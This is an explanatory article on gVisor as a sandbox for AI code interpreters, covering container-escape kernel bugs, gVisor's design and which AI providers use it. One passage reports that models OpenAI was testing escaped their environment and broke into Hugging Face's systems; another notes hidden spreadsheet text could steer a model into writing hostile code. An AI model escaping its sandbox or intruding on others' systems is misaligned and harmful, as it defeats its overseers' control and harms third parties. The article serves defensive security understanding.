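# gVisor as a sandbox for AI code interpreters

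## What is gVisor, and why would an AI code interpreter need it?

gVisor is open-source software for running untrusted programs on Linux machines. It is a kernel, the core part of an operating system, but it runs as an ordinary program on top of the machine's real Linux kernel and does for the untrusted program most of what that kernel would otherwise do. Google released it on 2 May 2018. Lacasse (2018), in *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*, presented it as lighter than a virtual machine and safer than a container, two older ways of keeping programs apart. The need came from inside the company: Brewer (2020), in *gVisor*, recalls that Google adopted containers early for its own systems and then realized that it had to make them more secure.

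In 2026 Google began handing gVisor over to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the Linux Foundation subsidiary to which it had earlier given Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers. The foundation accepted gVisor on 28 September (Perot and Chen, 2026, *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*), and the plan is to change the voting rules so that Google can no longer decide matters alone. The project now advertises mainly to people who run AI systems. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* lists uses that include code written by language models and exploratory data science. These more or less describe the work of a code interpreter, the feature of an AI assistant that runs model-written code, usually Python, on the provider's servers.

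### A spreadsheet on a shared machine

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks the assistant for a chart by month. The model writes some Python, and one of the provider's servers runs it. To keep costs down, that server is also running Python for many other users.

On the server, the user's Python is a process, meaning a running program with its own memory that other processes normally cannot read. A process can do little more than arithmetic on its own. To open the spreadsheet, obtain more memory, start a second thread or send data over a network, it needs the kernel, which runs in a privileged mode of the processor and controls the hardware. The process sends the kernel a request in a fixed format, known as a system call, and gets a result back. Even `import pandas`, which loads a popular data-analysis package, makes many system calls, because Python has to find,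 open and read a long series of files.

Nobody has checked the twenty lines. The user may have asked for hostile code, a downloaded package may contain it, or text hidden in a cell of the spreadsheet may have led the model to write it. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the manual for the sandboxing feature of Google's Kubernetes service, puts AI agents that generate and run code in the same risk group as customers who upload their own programs. It warns that untrusted code could crash a server, copy another tenant's data from memory or disk, or reach the provider's other cloud services.

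### One kernel bug away

The usual way to separate such sessions is to put each in a container, a group of processes that the kernel limits to part of the machine. Linux uses namespaces to give the group its own view of files, processes and network connections, and cgroups to cap its memory and processor time. From the inside, a container looks like a separate computer, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the host kernel, and their processes make system calls directly to it.

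That matters because kernels have bugs, and a program can trigger some of them just by making system calls. gVisor's *Security Model* describes a typical attack, in which a program opens some combination of files and sockets (communication endpoints), passes malformed arguments, and perhaps runs several threads at once to trigger a rare timing error. If this works, the attacker may gain the kernel's privileges. Namespaces and cgroups don't help then, because the kernel enforces them.

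On 29 April 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed a bug called Copy Fail, together with working attack code. The bug shows how little an attacker may need. Programs can ask the Linux kernel to do cryptography for them through an interface named AF_ALG. A flaw behind that interface let any user who could open an AF_ALG socket write into the page cache, the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory (Docker, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* adds that the attack wrote four bytes at a time, worked unmodified on most Linux distributions, and never touched the file on disk, so tools that look for altered files did not detect it. Kernels going back to 2017 had the flaw. Reports of real attacks appeared within a day, according to UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026).

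In the spreadsheet case, a container with default settings could open the socket. The whole host shares one page cache, so, as Docker points out, every other container that uses the same file gets the altered version. If a provider starts all its sessions from one image (the package of files from which a container starts), they would all have the same Python libraries. A hostile session could change a few bytes of a shared library in memory, and another session's Python would then load and run the attacker's instructions, with access to that session's spreadsheet.

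Bugs of this kind are not rare. The gVisor project lists serious vulnerabilities, drawn mostly from Google's own security bulletins, with 28 entries for 2025 and 25 for only part of 2026. A few are in software other than the kernel, but most could let code in a container reach the machine underneath. Google has sold container hosting for years, yet in a July 2026 notice on another such bug, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* warn that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary". The notice also lists clusters that use Google's sandboxing feature as unaffected. This is weak evidence for gVisor, though, because Google offers gVisor only on a version of Linux that the bug did not affect.

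### Why a filter has to stay wide

An obvious remedy is to forbid the dangerous system calls. The Linux feature seccomp can block or trap chosen system calls made by a process. Such a filter reduces the attack surface, which is the set of all interfaces through which hostile code could trigger a bug. A filter can work very well for a program that uses only a few known system calls, and it barely slows the program down.

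A code interpreter is nearly the opposite case, because its owner does not know which packages the model will import or which system calls they will make. Lacasse raised this problem in 2018, and also pointed out that a filter helps little when the bug is in a system call the program needs. General-purpose filters therefore err on the side of allowing calls. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". Neither that filter nor the Kubernetes default stopped Copy Fail.

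Docker's repair shows that tightening a filter everybody uses can break working programs. Its engineers first blocked AF_ALG in the ordinary call that creates sockets. An older call, `socketcall`, does the same job but passes its arguments through a pointer, which seccomp cannot follow. The engineers therefore blocked `socketcall` completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. But leaving it open would have been unsafe, because even a 64-bit process can switch modes and use it. In the next release they restored `socketcall` and moved the block to AppArmor and SELinux, security modules that run checks when the kernel creates a socket. On a host that runs neither module, programs can still reach the bug through `socketcall` until someone patches the kernel.

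GhostLock, which became public in July 2026, is harder still to filter. The bug is in the code that lets threads wait for one another. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) states that all of Red Hat's standard kernels contain this code and that no setting turns it off. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, the attack uses only regular threading calls, takes about five seconds and can escape containers. Numerical Python packages use threads all the time, so a filter would have to refuse only the unusual variant of the call that leads to the faulty code. One could write that filter only after somebody had found the bug, which had been in Linux since 2011.

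### Three designs

If untrusted code must be free to make almost any system call, the remaining option is to change which kernel receives those calls. Virtual machines and gVisor both do this. The start times and overheads in the table are Google Cloud's figures for its own service, where the virtual machines are microVMs, a slimmed-down kind.

| | Kernel security features alone | Virtual machine | gVisor |
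|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the program's system calls | The host kernel | A guest Linux kernel | A kernel in user space, the Sentry |
| What an attacker has to break | The host kernel, through any call the filter admits | Usually the guest kernel, then the software that runs the virtual machine | The Sentry, then the host kernel through a narrow filter |
| Start time | About that of an ordinary program | One to two seconds | Under 0.2 seconds |
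| Fixed overhead | Almost none | 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core | Low, and it varies with use |
| Main drawback | One shared kernel | Memory and start-up cost | Slower system calls, some missing features |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles system calls from the program inside. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine and handles the limited set of events in which it needs something from the real computer. An attacker who uses Copy Fail or GhostLock against the guest kernel therefore gains control of a computer that contains only the attacker's own session. The gVisor project's introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but says their drawback is that the host has to set memory aside for each one and boot a full second Linux inside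 it.

This overhead adds up when a code interpreter has many sessions open. By Google Cloud's overhead figures, a thousand open sessions in microVMs take about 127 GiB of memory and the equivalent of 250 processor cores before any of them runs code. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) estimates that an AI agent can be idle for 90 to 95 percent of an interactive session while it waits for the model or a person. Many cloud servers are also virtual machines themselves, and running microVMs inside them requires special support that not every machine type has.

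gVisor keeps the second kernel and drops the simulated computer. Its main component, the Sentry, is a kernel that Google's engineers wrote from scratch in Go, a programming language that rules out many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. It runs in user space, which means without the processor's privileged mode, like any other program. gVisor intercepts each system call that the sandboxed Python makes, and the Sentry carries it out with its own code for files, memory, threads and networking. It never simply passes a call on to the host kernel. To the host, the Sentry looks like one more program, which can take memory when the session needs it and give it back afterwards.

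The Sentry still has to make some system calls to the host, and a seccomp filter restricts them. Seccomp works much better here than when applied directly to user code, because the filter only has to allow the calls the Sentry makes, rather than any call an unknown Python package might make. The Sentry is a single program whose developers know exactly which calls it needs, so the filter can be narrow and stay the same for every user.

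The gVisor project lists both of this year's bugs, Copy Fail and GhostLock, among the attacks that gVisor stops. With Copy Fail, the request for an AF_ALG socket goes to the Sentry, which by default has no permission to create sockets on the host. GhostLock comes closer to succeeding because the Sentry uses the host's thread-waiting code for its own purposes. But the attack depends on choosing the arguments of those calls, which the hostile program cannot do.

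The program runsc, short for "run Sandboxed Container", sets up and starts a gVisor sandbox. It replaces runc, the standard program for starting containers, and because the two are interchangeable, a provider can keep its existing container images and tools. Each container also has a companion process called the Gofer, which gives the Sentry access to the container's files on the host, so the Sentry doesn't need direct access to the host's disk.

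This design reduces compatibility and speed. Programs in the sandbox cannot use Linux features that the Sentry does not implement, and each system call takes longer than on the bare host. gVisor has also had trouble with its reputation. Perot and Chen, who work on gVisor, hold that it is as secure in practice as a virtual machine, and complain that auditors and regulators tend to treat virtualization itself as proof of safety.

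### What gVisor assumes about the attacker

gVisor's developers start from the assumption that the attacker is already inside. In this threat model, the account of whom a system must withstand and what they can do, the hostile code does not have to break into the Python process, because it is the Python process. It can make any system call it likes, with any arguments, from as many threads as it likes.

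The assistant's code may also run as root, the account to which Linux permits nearly everything. This is risky in an ordinary container because, with common settings, root inside the container is the same account as root on the host, and only the kernel's restrictions limit what it can do. In gVisor, root status exists only in the Sentry's records. According to gVisor's security documentation, even root can change only virtualized resources, such as the sandbox's own clock or kernel settings, and the sandbox still runs on the host as a process with minimal rights. A provider could therefore let the assistant install system packages as root without giving it any authority over the server.

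The developers also assume that the Sentry has bugs and that somebody will eventually take control of it, so they put the filter and the other Linux restrictions around it. Above all, they want to prevent a sandbox escape, which gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* defines as an issue that lets arbitrary code run on the host machine. An early post on the gVisor blog describes a slightly wider aim, which includes preventing code from spying on the host or on other processes there. Leaks through the processor hardware are a partial exception, for which gVisor relies on the host's own defences.

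None of this protects the contents of the sandbox from the code running in it. A hostile package in the sales session can read the sales spreadsheet and send the figures anywhere the provider's network rules allow. The gVisor project therefore advises giving each customer's work its own sandbox.

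## Which AI assistants and Google services run code in gVisor, and how is that known?

Anthropic and OpenAI have run their assistants' Python code in gVisor, and several Google cloud services also use it. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

The best evidence that a service runs code in gVisor is a statement by the company that operates it, although such statements go out of date and companies seldom announce a change of sandbox. The gVisor project's public list of users is weaker evidence, because companies can add themselves and some entries only repeat what a company wrote elsewhere. Code inside a session can also look for traces of the kernel that serves it. Traces that match gVisor's source code are strong evidence, but only about that session at that time.

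| Service | Best evidence that it uses gVisor | Date of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | Statement by Anthropic | May 2026 |
| Code interpreter in ChatGPT | Traces inside a session | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's research clusters | Statement by OpenAI, about "some higher-risk tasks" | June 2024 |
| GKE Sandbox, Cloud Run, App Engine | Statement by Google, which the gVisor project has since repeated | September 2020 |
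| Cloud Functions | Statement by Google | September 2020 |
| Agent Substrate | Statement by Google, which also mentions microVMs | November 2026 |

### Anthropic's account of claude.ai

The clearest case is claude.ai, the chat service for Anthropic's assistant Claude. Anthropic states in its May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude runs code there in a gVisor container on isolated infrastructure. Each session has its own file system, which disappears when the session ends. No code runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own servers and keeping customers away from each other's data, much as in the spreadsheet example.

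Not all Claude products run code in gVisor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works on the user's own machine, where it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Those tools restrict what a process can access, but the process still uses the machine's ordinary kernel. Claude Cowork, which does office work on the user's desktop, runs its code in a full virtual machine. Anthropic's reason is that Cowork's users, unlike programmers, can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe, so the isolation can't depend on their approval.

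Anthropic says that before launching code execution in claude.ai, it focused its security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, because gVisor had already faced well-resourced attackers for years. It now calls gVisor dependable and says the part that failed was a network proxy it had built for Cowork. This is useful evidence from a large user, but it is a report of no known failures, not the result of a test. Anthropic is also not fully independent, since it regularly contributes code to gVisor.

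Even this much detail is unusual. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a note on the post, software developer Willison (2026) complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Anthropic's post mentions a further boundary around the gVisor containers, at the level of the host infrastructure, but doesn't explain what it consists of.

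### A kernel version from 2016

For ChatGPT, the best-known clue is in the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, found these rules much more useful than OpenAI's official documentation of the code interpreter. Running Python inside the interpreter earns no reward, because that is what the feature is for. Researchers who think their code has escaped the sandbox must send OpenAI the output of `uname -a`, which prints the kernel's name and version. According to the rules, if the output shows Linux 4.4.0 with the build date `Sun Jan 10 15:06:54 PST 2016`, the code is still inside the sandbox.

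`uname` gets its answer through a system call, and in a gVisor sandbox the Sentry handles that call by returning fixed text from its own source code. This result therefore doesn't mean that the sandbox runs a kernel from January 2016, which would lack years of security fixes. Debian's *linux64.go*, a gVisor source file from December 2022 in the Linux distribution's archive, contains the same version number and the same date, down to the second. According to a comment in the file, gVisor's developers chose Linux 4.4 because it was a stable, long-term version whose system calls they could follow. They set the build time to that of a kernel compiled five minutes after the release. Torvalds (2016), in *Linux 4.4*, recorded the release at 15:01:32 that afternoon, which matches this interval.

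A real kernel's version string normally includes the time it was compiled, so an ordinary copy of Linux 4.4 would almost certainly show a different time. Someone could imitate gVisor's string, but OpenAI has no obvious reason to.

After a user mistook the version string for that of a real 2016 kernel, thundergolfer (2024), in *Update kernel version reported by uname -r*, asked gVisor's developers about raising the number. One developer replied that it had last been changed six years earlier. Perot added that raising it would also require adding placeholders for the system calls that Linux had gained since 4.4.

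gVisor's developers have since raised the kernel version it reports. gVisor's *version* (2026), a source file from May, gives the release as `4.19.0-gvisor` but keeps the 2016 build date. They raised the number because the standard C library checks whether the kernel is recent enough for each shared library a program loads. With the old number, this check rejected some modern libraries and produced a misleading error, as if the file did not exist. The string in OpenAI's rules is therefore the older form. A session on a current version of gVisor would show "gvisor" in the release string, unless the provider had changed it.

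### Boot messages and a crash

Another command, `dmesg`, normally prints the messages that a kernel recorded during startup. In *Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment*, pncnmnp (2026) used a paid account to ask ChatGPT to run it. The output began with `Starting gVisor...` and also included `Rewriting operating system in Javascript...` and `Checking naughty and nice process list...`.

None of this happened. `dmesg` normally reads a special file, `/dev/kmsg`, but ChatGPT's sandbox has no such file, so the command probably fell back on an older system call, `syslog`. The Sentry returns made-up messages for that call because real ones could reveal information about the host.

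gVisor's *Docker Quick Start* recommends `dmesg` as a way to check that a container is running in gVisor, but warns that an attacker could easily produce the same lines. With a chatbot there is another possible problem. The jokes are in public documentation, and a language model might recite them from memory without running anything.

Other results from the same investigation make that unlikely. When pncnmnp looked up the processor details, the model name was listed as "unknown" and the cache size as 8,192 KB. gVisor hard-codes both values, whatever the real processor. In a later test, a small program kept requesting memory until, after about 3,520 MB, the whole sandbox crashed and the session's files were lost. The resulting error included the words `urpc method "containerManager.WaitPID" failed`. runsc uses a channel called urpc to send commands to the Sentry, so this message came from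 gVisor's own tools on the host side and not from the test program.

The investigation also found evidence of what runs beneath gVisor in ChatGPT's sandbox. The CPUID instruction, which lets a program query the processor without a system call, returned the signature of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. From this, pncnmnp infers that OpenAI runs the sandboxes on virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

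Several users' sandboxes may still share one large virtual machine. The session reported 56 processors, but a speed test found that it could use only about four at once. A commenter who appears to have worked on the code interpreter at OpenAI had said that containers share the processors. If users do share a virtual machine, gVisor is the main barrier between them, and the virtual machine protects only what is outside it. The sharing is a guess based on a few sessions on one account, and a hypervisor can report false information about the processor.

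A user cannot easily tell from inside a session how OpenAI has configured gVisor, how strict the filter around the Sentry is, what other restrictions the host applies, or how much OpenAI has changed the code. The changes may be extensive, since Perot and Chen count OpenAI among the companies with the resources to adapt gVisor to their own needs.

### What OpenAI itself has said

In its list of users, the gVisor project writes that OpenAI uses gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", such as code execution. This doesn't quite confirm that ChatGPT runs code in gVisor. The quoted words come from OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), a post about the computers on which the company develops its models. OpenAI did not specify the tasks there, and the gVisor project added the phrase about code execution.

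Perot and Chen provide better evidence. In October 2026 they named OpenAI and Anthropic as gVisor adopters and said that OpenAI would continue to contribute to the project. They are well placed to know, but they do not specify which OpenAI products use gVisor.

OpenAI may not use gVisor everywhere. In the conference talk *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj (2026), an engineer who works on OpenAI's infrastructure for agents, explained gVisor's design but advised founders to start with microVMs. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that microVMs were OpenAI's own approach to agent sandboxes. However, advice to founders does not show what ChatGPT runs on, and pncnmnp had found gVisor there only a few weeks earlier.

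OpenAI may also have stopped using gVisor for some of the research tasks that ran in it in 2024. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company now required stronger isolation for research work that runs model-written code, but it did not name a technology.

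### Google's own services

Google's record goes back further. In September 2020, Brewer, a Google vice-president, listed four services that use gVisor:

- GKE Sandbox, an optional feature of Google's Kubernetes service
- App Engine, in its standard version, which hosts web applications
- Cloud Run, which runs containers without asking customers to manage servers
- Cloud Functions, which runs short pieces of code in response to events

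Customers have to switch on GKE Sandbox, whereas the other three services came with gVisor built in. Brewer wrote the post after a Linux bug was discovered that could let code escape from containers. He explained that customers of these three services had received no patching instructions because they were already safe. The post doesn't say when the services adopted gVisor, so it shows only that they had done so by 2020.

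More recent lists come from the gVisor project. In *New to this group*, Pallapothu (2024) asked the project's mailing list how widely companies used gVisor in practice. Perot replied that Google used it for App Engine, Cloud Run and GKE Sandbox, as well as for internal work. The project's list of users now names the same three services, followed by "and more", and gives Google's total as millions of sandboxes a day. Cloud Functions is missing from both lists, perhaps because Google renamed it Cloud Run functions in 2024.

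gVisor's *Applications*, a page of the documentation, presents Cloud Run as proof that gVisor can handle whatever programs customers bring. But a program on Cloud Run is not necessarily in gVisor. Google also offers a second-generation environment there, which gives programs a full Linux kernel.

None of these statements mentions code execution in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, or in Vertex AI, its platform for developers. Both are obvious candidates, given what Perot wrote about internal use, but it would be an inference to say that Google runs Gemini's Python in gVisor.

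Google does connect gVisor with AI in Agent Substrate, a system that runs large numbers of agents and reached version 1.0 in November 2026. When an agent is idle, Agent Substrate saves its memory and files and gives its place on the machine to another agent. When the next request arrives, it restores the idle agent in less than half a second. Google pairs the system with gVisor for running untrusted code but also mentions microVMs for this, so a customer would have to check which one a given installation uses.

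Among other companies, Snowflake's use of gVisor is probably the closest to a code interpreter. Its data platform runs customers' own Python functions in gVisor, on machines that many customers share. According to the gVisor blog, Tencent uses gVisor when training AI agents.

### Handing gVisor to a foundation

Until this autumn, all these companies depended on a project that Google owned outright. A direct competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore made the final decisions about part of their security. They could have copied the code and maintained it themselves, since the licence allows it, but maintaining a kernel is a lot of work.

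Google applied to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation three weeks before the acceptance in late September. The gift includes gVisor's name and trademarks. gVisor enters at a level that the foundation, confusingly, calls "Sandbox". Perot and Chen set out the next steps in early October:

| When | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Within weeks | Developers from other companies can approve and merge code |
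| Within weeks | Google's internal tests can no longer block a change |
| Within months | The code moves out of Google's account on GitHub, the site that hosts it |
| Within months | The new voting rules take effect, with votes counted by organisation |
| Within months | The project prepares for the foundation's next level, "Incubation" |

Three companies have promised to provide long-term maintainers: Ant Group, a Chinese payments company; Modal, which rents out computing power; and Tines, which makes automation software. OpenAI, Tencent and Nvidia will continue to contribute.

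Perot and Chen give several reasons for the move besides gVisor's trouble with auditors. Google and some other large users have private changes to the Linux kernel that make gVisor faster. Linux's maintainers declined to adopt these changes because, according to Perot and Chen, gVisor belonged entirely to Google. Independent ownership might remove that objection and let smaller users benefit too. Perot and Chen also hope to see uses that a company has little commercial reason to fund, such as running Linux programs on a Mac or isolating applications on a Linux desktop.

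Perot and Chen's other main argument is that cloud providers probably haven't offered gVisor more widely because Google controlled the project. Only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general-purpose computing that runs on gVisor, even though bug reports show that many people install it themselves on other clouds. Google's control may be part of the reason, but Perot and Chen reach this conclusion mostly by elimination, and at least one other explanation is possible. Some providers may see little need for a second kind of sandbox, such as Amazon, which already has its own microVM software, Firecracker.

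Google Cloud announced the donation in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026). Bradstock, who manages Google's Kubernetes products, argues there that AI agents need the kind of open, neutral foundation that Kubernetes gave to containers. Google donated Agent Substrate at the same time, so it also has a commercial interest in making this set of tools the standard.

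Perot and Chen argue that the donation does not mean Google is abandoning its sandbox, which would make little sense just when the need for cheap, secure sandboxes has become so clear. Companies can use donations like this to drop a project politely.

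## What happens inside gVisor when Python makes a system call?

Python makes system calls in a gVisor sandbox the same way it does on any other Linux machine. It puts the call's number in one of the processor's registers (small storage slots that instructions work on) and the arguments in others. Then it executes the `syscall` instruction, which normally switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps into the host kernel. In gVisor, a component called the platform directs the request to the Sentry instead. gVisor has had several platforms, but the Sentry does the same work under all of them.

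### Three calls and their results

The simplest call is `getpid`, which Python makes when a script runs `os.getpid()` to get its own process ID. The Sentry looks up the caller in its table of the sandbox's processes and returns the ID. As gVisor's introduction for security researchers points out, these IDs mean nothing outside the sandbox, and the Sentry can find them without making a host system call.

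The script might start a second process to unpack a compressed file and read the output through a pipe, a one-way channel between two processes. Both processes are in the sandbox, so the pipe is a buffer in the Sentry's memory. If data is waiting, the Sentry copies it to the script.

If the pipe is empty, the reader has to wait, which may involve the host. The Sentry runs each sandboxed thread as a goroutine, a lightweight thread that Go schedules itself. When one goroutine has to wait, Go looks for another to run. If there is none, Go may put the underlying host thread to sleep with `futex`, Linux's call for waiting. Tan and He (2021), in *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*, describe this as a common source of unexpected host calls. Go chooses the call's arguments, which refer to the Sentry's own memory and not to the pipe. Through these calls, the Sentry uses the thread-waiting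 code that contains the GhostLock bug.

The third case is a file on the host, such as the sales spreadsheet. When pandas reads it, the Sentry finds the open file in its own records and determines which part to read. It may then make a new `read` call to the host, on a file that the Gofer has opened for it. The program influences this second call by choosing the file and the amount of data, but the Sentry composes the call, so the program cannot set its arguments or flags directly. gVisor's security documentation compares this to a virtual machine whose disk is a file on the host, where a read inside the machine also leads to a read outside it. Some file requests go through the Gofer itself, which is slower.

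A few requests never reach the Sentry. Linux places a small library called the vDSO in every process so that programs can, for example, read the clock without entering the kernel. The Sentry supplies its own version of this library, and Tan and He found that calls through it took almost the same time as on plain Linux. The Sentry's version covered only some of the calls they needed, so they extended it.

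Unlike gVisor, an older kind of sandbox inspects each system call and lets it go ahead if it looks harmless. As with a seccomp filter, the program can still reach any kernel bug behind an approved call. In a program with several threads, one thread can also change a call's arguments in memory after the sandbox has checked them but before the kernel uses them. gVisor avoids both problems because the original call never continues into the host kernel.

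### What the platform does

According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, a platform must intercept system calls, switch between the program and the Sentry, and arrange memory. It creates an address space for each process, the set of memory addresses the process can use. The Sentry then has the platform run the program's code in that address space until something happens that needs a kernel.

Between those events, the program's instructions run directly on the processor. For example, gVisor is not involved in the arithmetic when the script adds up a column of sales figures already in memory. The overhead of a platform therefore depends on how often the program needs the kernel and how long each switch to the Sentry and back takes.

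### ptrace, the retired default

gVisor's first default platform used ptrace, the Linux facility that lets a debugger stop another process and look inside it. gVisor's *package ptrace* describes how the Sentry created a child process for each address space and attached itself to it as a debugger would.

The Sentry started the child with the `PTRACE_SYSEMU` option, so Linux lets the child run until it attempts a system call, then stops it without executing the call. Linux switches to the Sentry, which reads the child's registers, carries out the request with its own code and writes the result back into the registers. Linux then switches back to the child, and the program continues with the result in the usual register.

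This works almost anywhere, including on virtual machines, but it is slow for programs that call the kernel often because each call requires switching from one process to another and back. *gVisor Systrap platform* (Perot, 2023) announced on 13 June 2023 that Systrap had become the default. The ptrace platform is still in gVisor's code, but the developers no longer support it and expect to remove it.

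### Systrap

Systrap also runs the program's code in child processes of the Sentry and uses ptrace to start them. After that, the program and the Sentry communicate mainly through shared memory.

The threads that run the program's code are known as stub threads. Before the program can run in one, gVisor installs a seccomp filter that traps the program's system calls. It also sets up a signal handler and a piece of memory that the thread shares with the Sentry. A signal is Linux's way of interrupting a thread, and a handler is the function that runs when the signal arrives. From the accounts in gVisor's *The systrap platform* and gVisor's *package systrap*, a call then goes as follows:

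1. Python executes `syscall`, and the processor enters the host kernel. The seccomp filter applies before the kernel starts on the call itself, so the call goes no further.
2. The host kernel sends the thread a signal named SIGSYS. It saves the thread's registers, which contain the call's number and arguments, in the shared memory.
3. The signal handler starts and marks the request as ready.
4. The Sentry, which has been checking the shared memory for requests, reads the saved registers and carries out the call.
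5. The Sentry writes the result into the saved registers and marks the request as finished. If the stub thread has gone to sleep, the Sentry wakes it with a `futex` call.
6. The handler ends. Linux restores the thread's registers from the saved copy, which now includes the result, and Python carries on.

Under Systrap, a `getpid` call involves the host kernel in steps 1, 2 and 6, and sometimes in step 5. When gVisor's documentation says that `getpid` makes no host call, it means that the Sentry can find the result without one. The host kernel still helps to pass the call to the Sentry and return the result, but it never runs its own code for `getpid`.

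This first version was already faster than ptrace. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) explains how the developers removed most of the remaining delay, which came from running the seccomp filter and preparing the signal. A program that jumps directly to the code that contacts the Sentry needs neither step. The obvious way to do this is to replace the `syscall` instruction in memory with a jump.

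The `syscall` instruction is only two bytes long, too short to replace with a jump to an arbitrary address. *zpoline* (Yasukata, Tazaki and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the main difficulty for any tool that rewrites system calls. But programs usually load the call's number into a register immediately beforehand, with a five-byte `mov` instruction. Together the two instructions take up seven bytes, exactly the length of a suitable jump.

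When the signal handler finds this pattern, it notifies the Sentry, and gVisor overwrites both instructions with the jump. The jump leads to a trampoline, a short piece of code that does the same job as the signal handler. The next time Python reaches that point, it goes straight to the trampoline, without the filter or the signal. Overwriting `mov` erases the system call's number, so gVisor makes a separate trampoline for each place it patches and stores the number and the return address in it. According to gVisor's *package usertrap*, the table of trampolines must be in the first two gigabytes of the address space because the jump has room only for a short address.

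If a thread executes the old `mov` just before another thread causes gVisor to patch the code, the first thread will continue in the middle of the new jump. The developers chose the table's address so that the byte at this point is an invalid instruction. The thread faults there, and gVisor recognises the location and sends the thread back to the start of the jump.

The jump saves time but has no role in security. Hostile code could avoid it by making system calls in an unusual way, but the seccomp filter would still catch them, as it does any call that gVisor has not patched. When Bogomolov wrote, the technique worked only on x86 processors, which most servers use, and not on ARM processors, which many cloud providers also offer.

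### KVM

The other supported platform uses KVM, the part of Linux that gives programs access to the processor's virtualization hardware. An x86 processor has privilege levels called rings, with kernels running in ring 0 and ordinary programs in ring 3. It also has a guest mode for virtual machines, which has its own ring 0 and ring 3. Code in the guest's ring 0 has no authority over the host.

Under the KVM platform, Python runs in the guest's ring 3 and the Sentry runs in the guest's ring 0, where a virtual machine would usually run its guest Linux kernel. Pratt, a gVisor developer, explained how this works on the project's mailing list in *How gvisor trap to syscall handler in kvm platform* (2018). When a program executes `syscall`, the processor jumps to the address in a particular register, which the platform sets to the address of the Sentry's handler. Part of the Sentry is mapped into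 the upper range of every program's address space, so the processor can jump there immediately. A `getpid` call can go from Python to the Sentry and back without entering the host kernel.

The Sentry also serves as the virtual machine monitor. The same program acts as the kernel in guest mode and runs as an ordinary Linux process in host mode. Its memory has the same layout in both modes, so most of its code works the same way in either. It switches only when it must, to guest mode to run Python and to host mode to make system calls to the host.

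Reading the spreadsheet from the host requires such a switch. The Sentry executes its own `syscall` instruction, and the processor jumps to the same handler as for Python's calls. The handler then executes `HLT`, which normally halts the processor but in a virtual machine returns control to the host side. The Sentry makes the call from there.

A reader on the mailing list asked why people call gVisor a user-space kernel if it runs in ring 0. Pratt answered that gVisor gets what it needs from the host through normal system calls, like any other program. It has no virtual disk or network card, and it uses KVM mostly to intercept calls quickly.

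The switch between guest and host is slow, however, and Google's engineers have tried to speed it up. In July 2022, Vagin proposed in *KVM/x86* a change to Linux that would let the Sentry ask the host kernel to run a system call directly, without first returning to the Sentry's host side. The host would still apply the Sentry's seccomp filter. Corbet (2022) reports in *Direct host system calls from KVM* that the change cut the time for a call from about 2.1 microseconds to 1.0. One Linux developer objected strongly to the way it exposed system calls inside the kernel, and another found the idea of running arbitrary calls from KVM "mildly terrifying".

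Vagin disclosed in the proposal that Google's kernel contains a KVM-like subsystem that Google built for gVisor, and that Ant had private code for the same purpose. Perot and Chen complained in 2026 that smaller users have to do without private kernel changes, which probably include these two.

### Page faults and address spaces

Python also needs a kernel when it uses new memory. When the script creates a large table, Python asks for a range of memory, but a kernel usually supplies it only when the program uses it. The first time the script writes to a new part of the table, there is no physical memory at that address, so the processor interrupts the script for the kernel to supply some. This is called a page fault, and loading a large dataset can cause many thousands of them.

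Under Systrap, the host kernel turns the fault into a signal, usually SIGSEGV, which would crash an ordinary program. In gVisor, the same handler that deals with system calls passes the fault to the Sentry, which checks whether the program had asked for memory at that address. If so, the Sentry maps memory there and lets the program repeat the instruction. If not, the program gets the same error it would get on Linux.

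According to Pratt, the Sentry represents the sandbox's physical memory as files of effectively unlimited size on the host. A platform can map part of such a file into any address space, so two Python processes can share memory if the same part is mapped into both of their address spaces.

The platforms implement address spaces differently. Under Systrap, each address space is a separate child process on the host. If the script starts four workers with Python's `multiprocessing` module, extra processes appear on the host, but their host process IDs are unrelated to the ones that `os.getpid()` returns. Under KVM, each address space is a set of page tables, which the processor uses to translate a program's addresses. The Sentry maintains these tables itself, as any kernel does.

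KVM has a second set of page tables beneath the Sentry's that maps to the machine's physical memory. Tan and He found that programs that often allocate and free memory can spend a lot of time on faults at this second level and on the host call that reserves space. They advised changing the program or having gVisor keep some freed memory for reuse. They were writing about a payment company's services, but a data-analysis session could plausibly have the same problem because pandas creates many temporary copies of its data.

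### The getpid benchmark

gVisor's developers measure how long interception takes by running `getpid` in a loop on a single thread. Bogomolov says no useful program does this. However, once the call reaches the Sentry, or the kernel on plain Linux, finding the process number takes almost no time, so nearly all of the measured time is spent getting the call there and returning the result.

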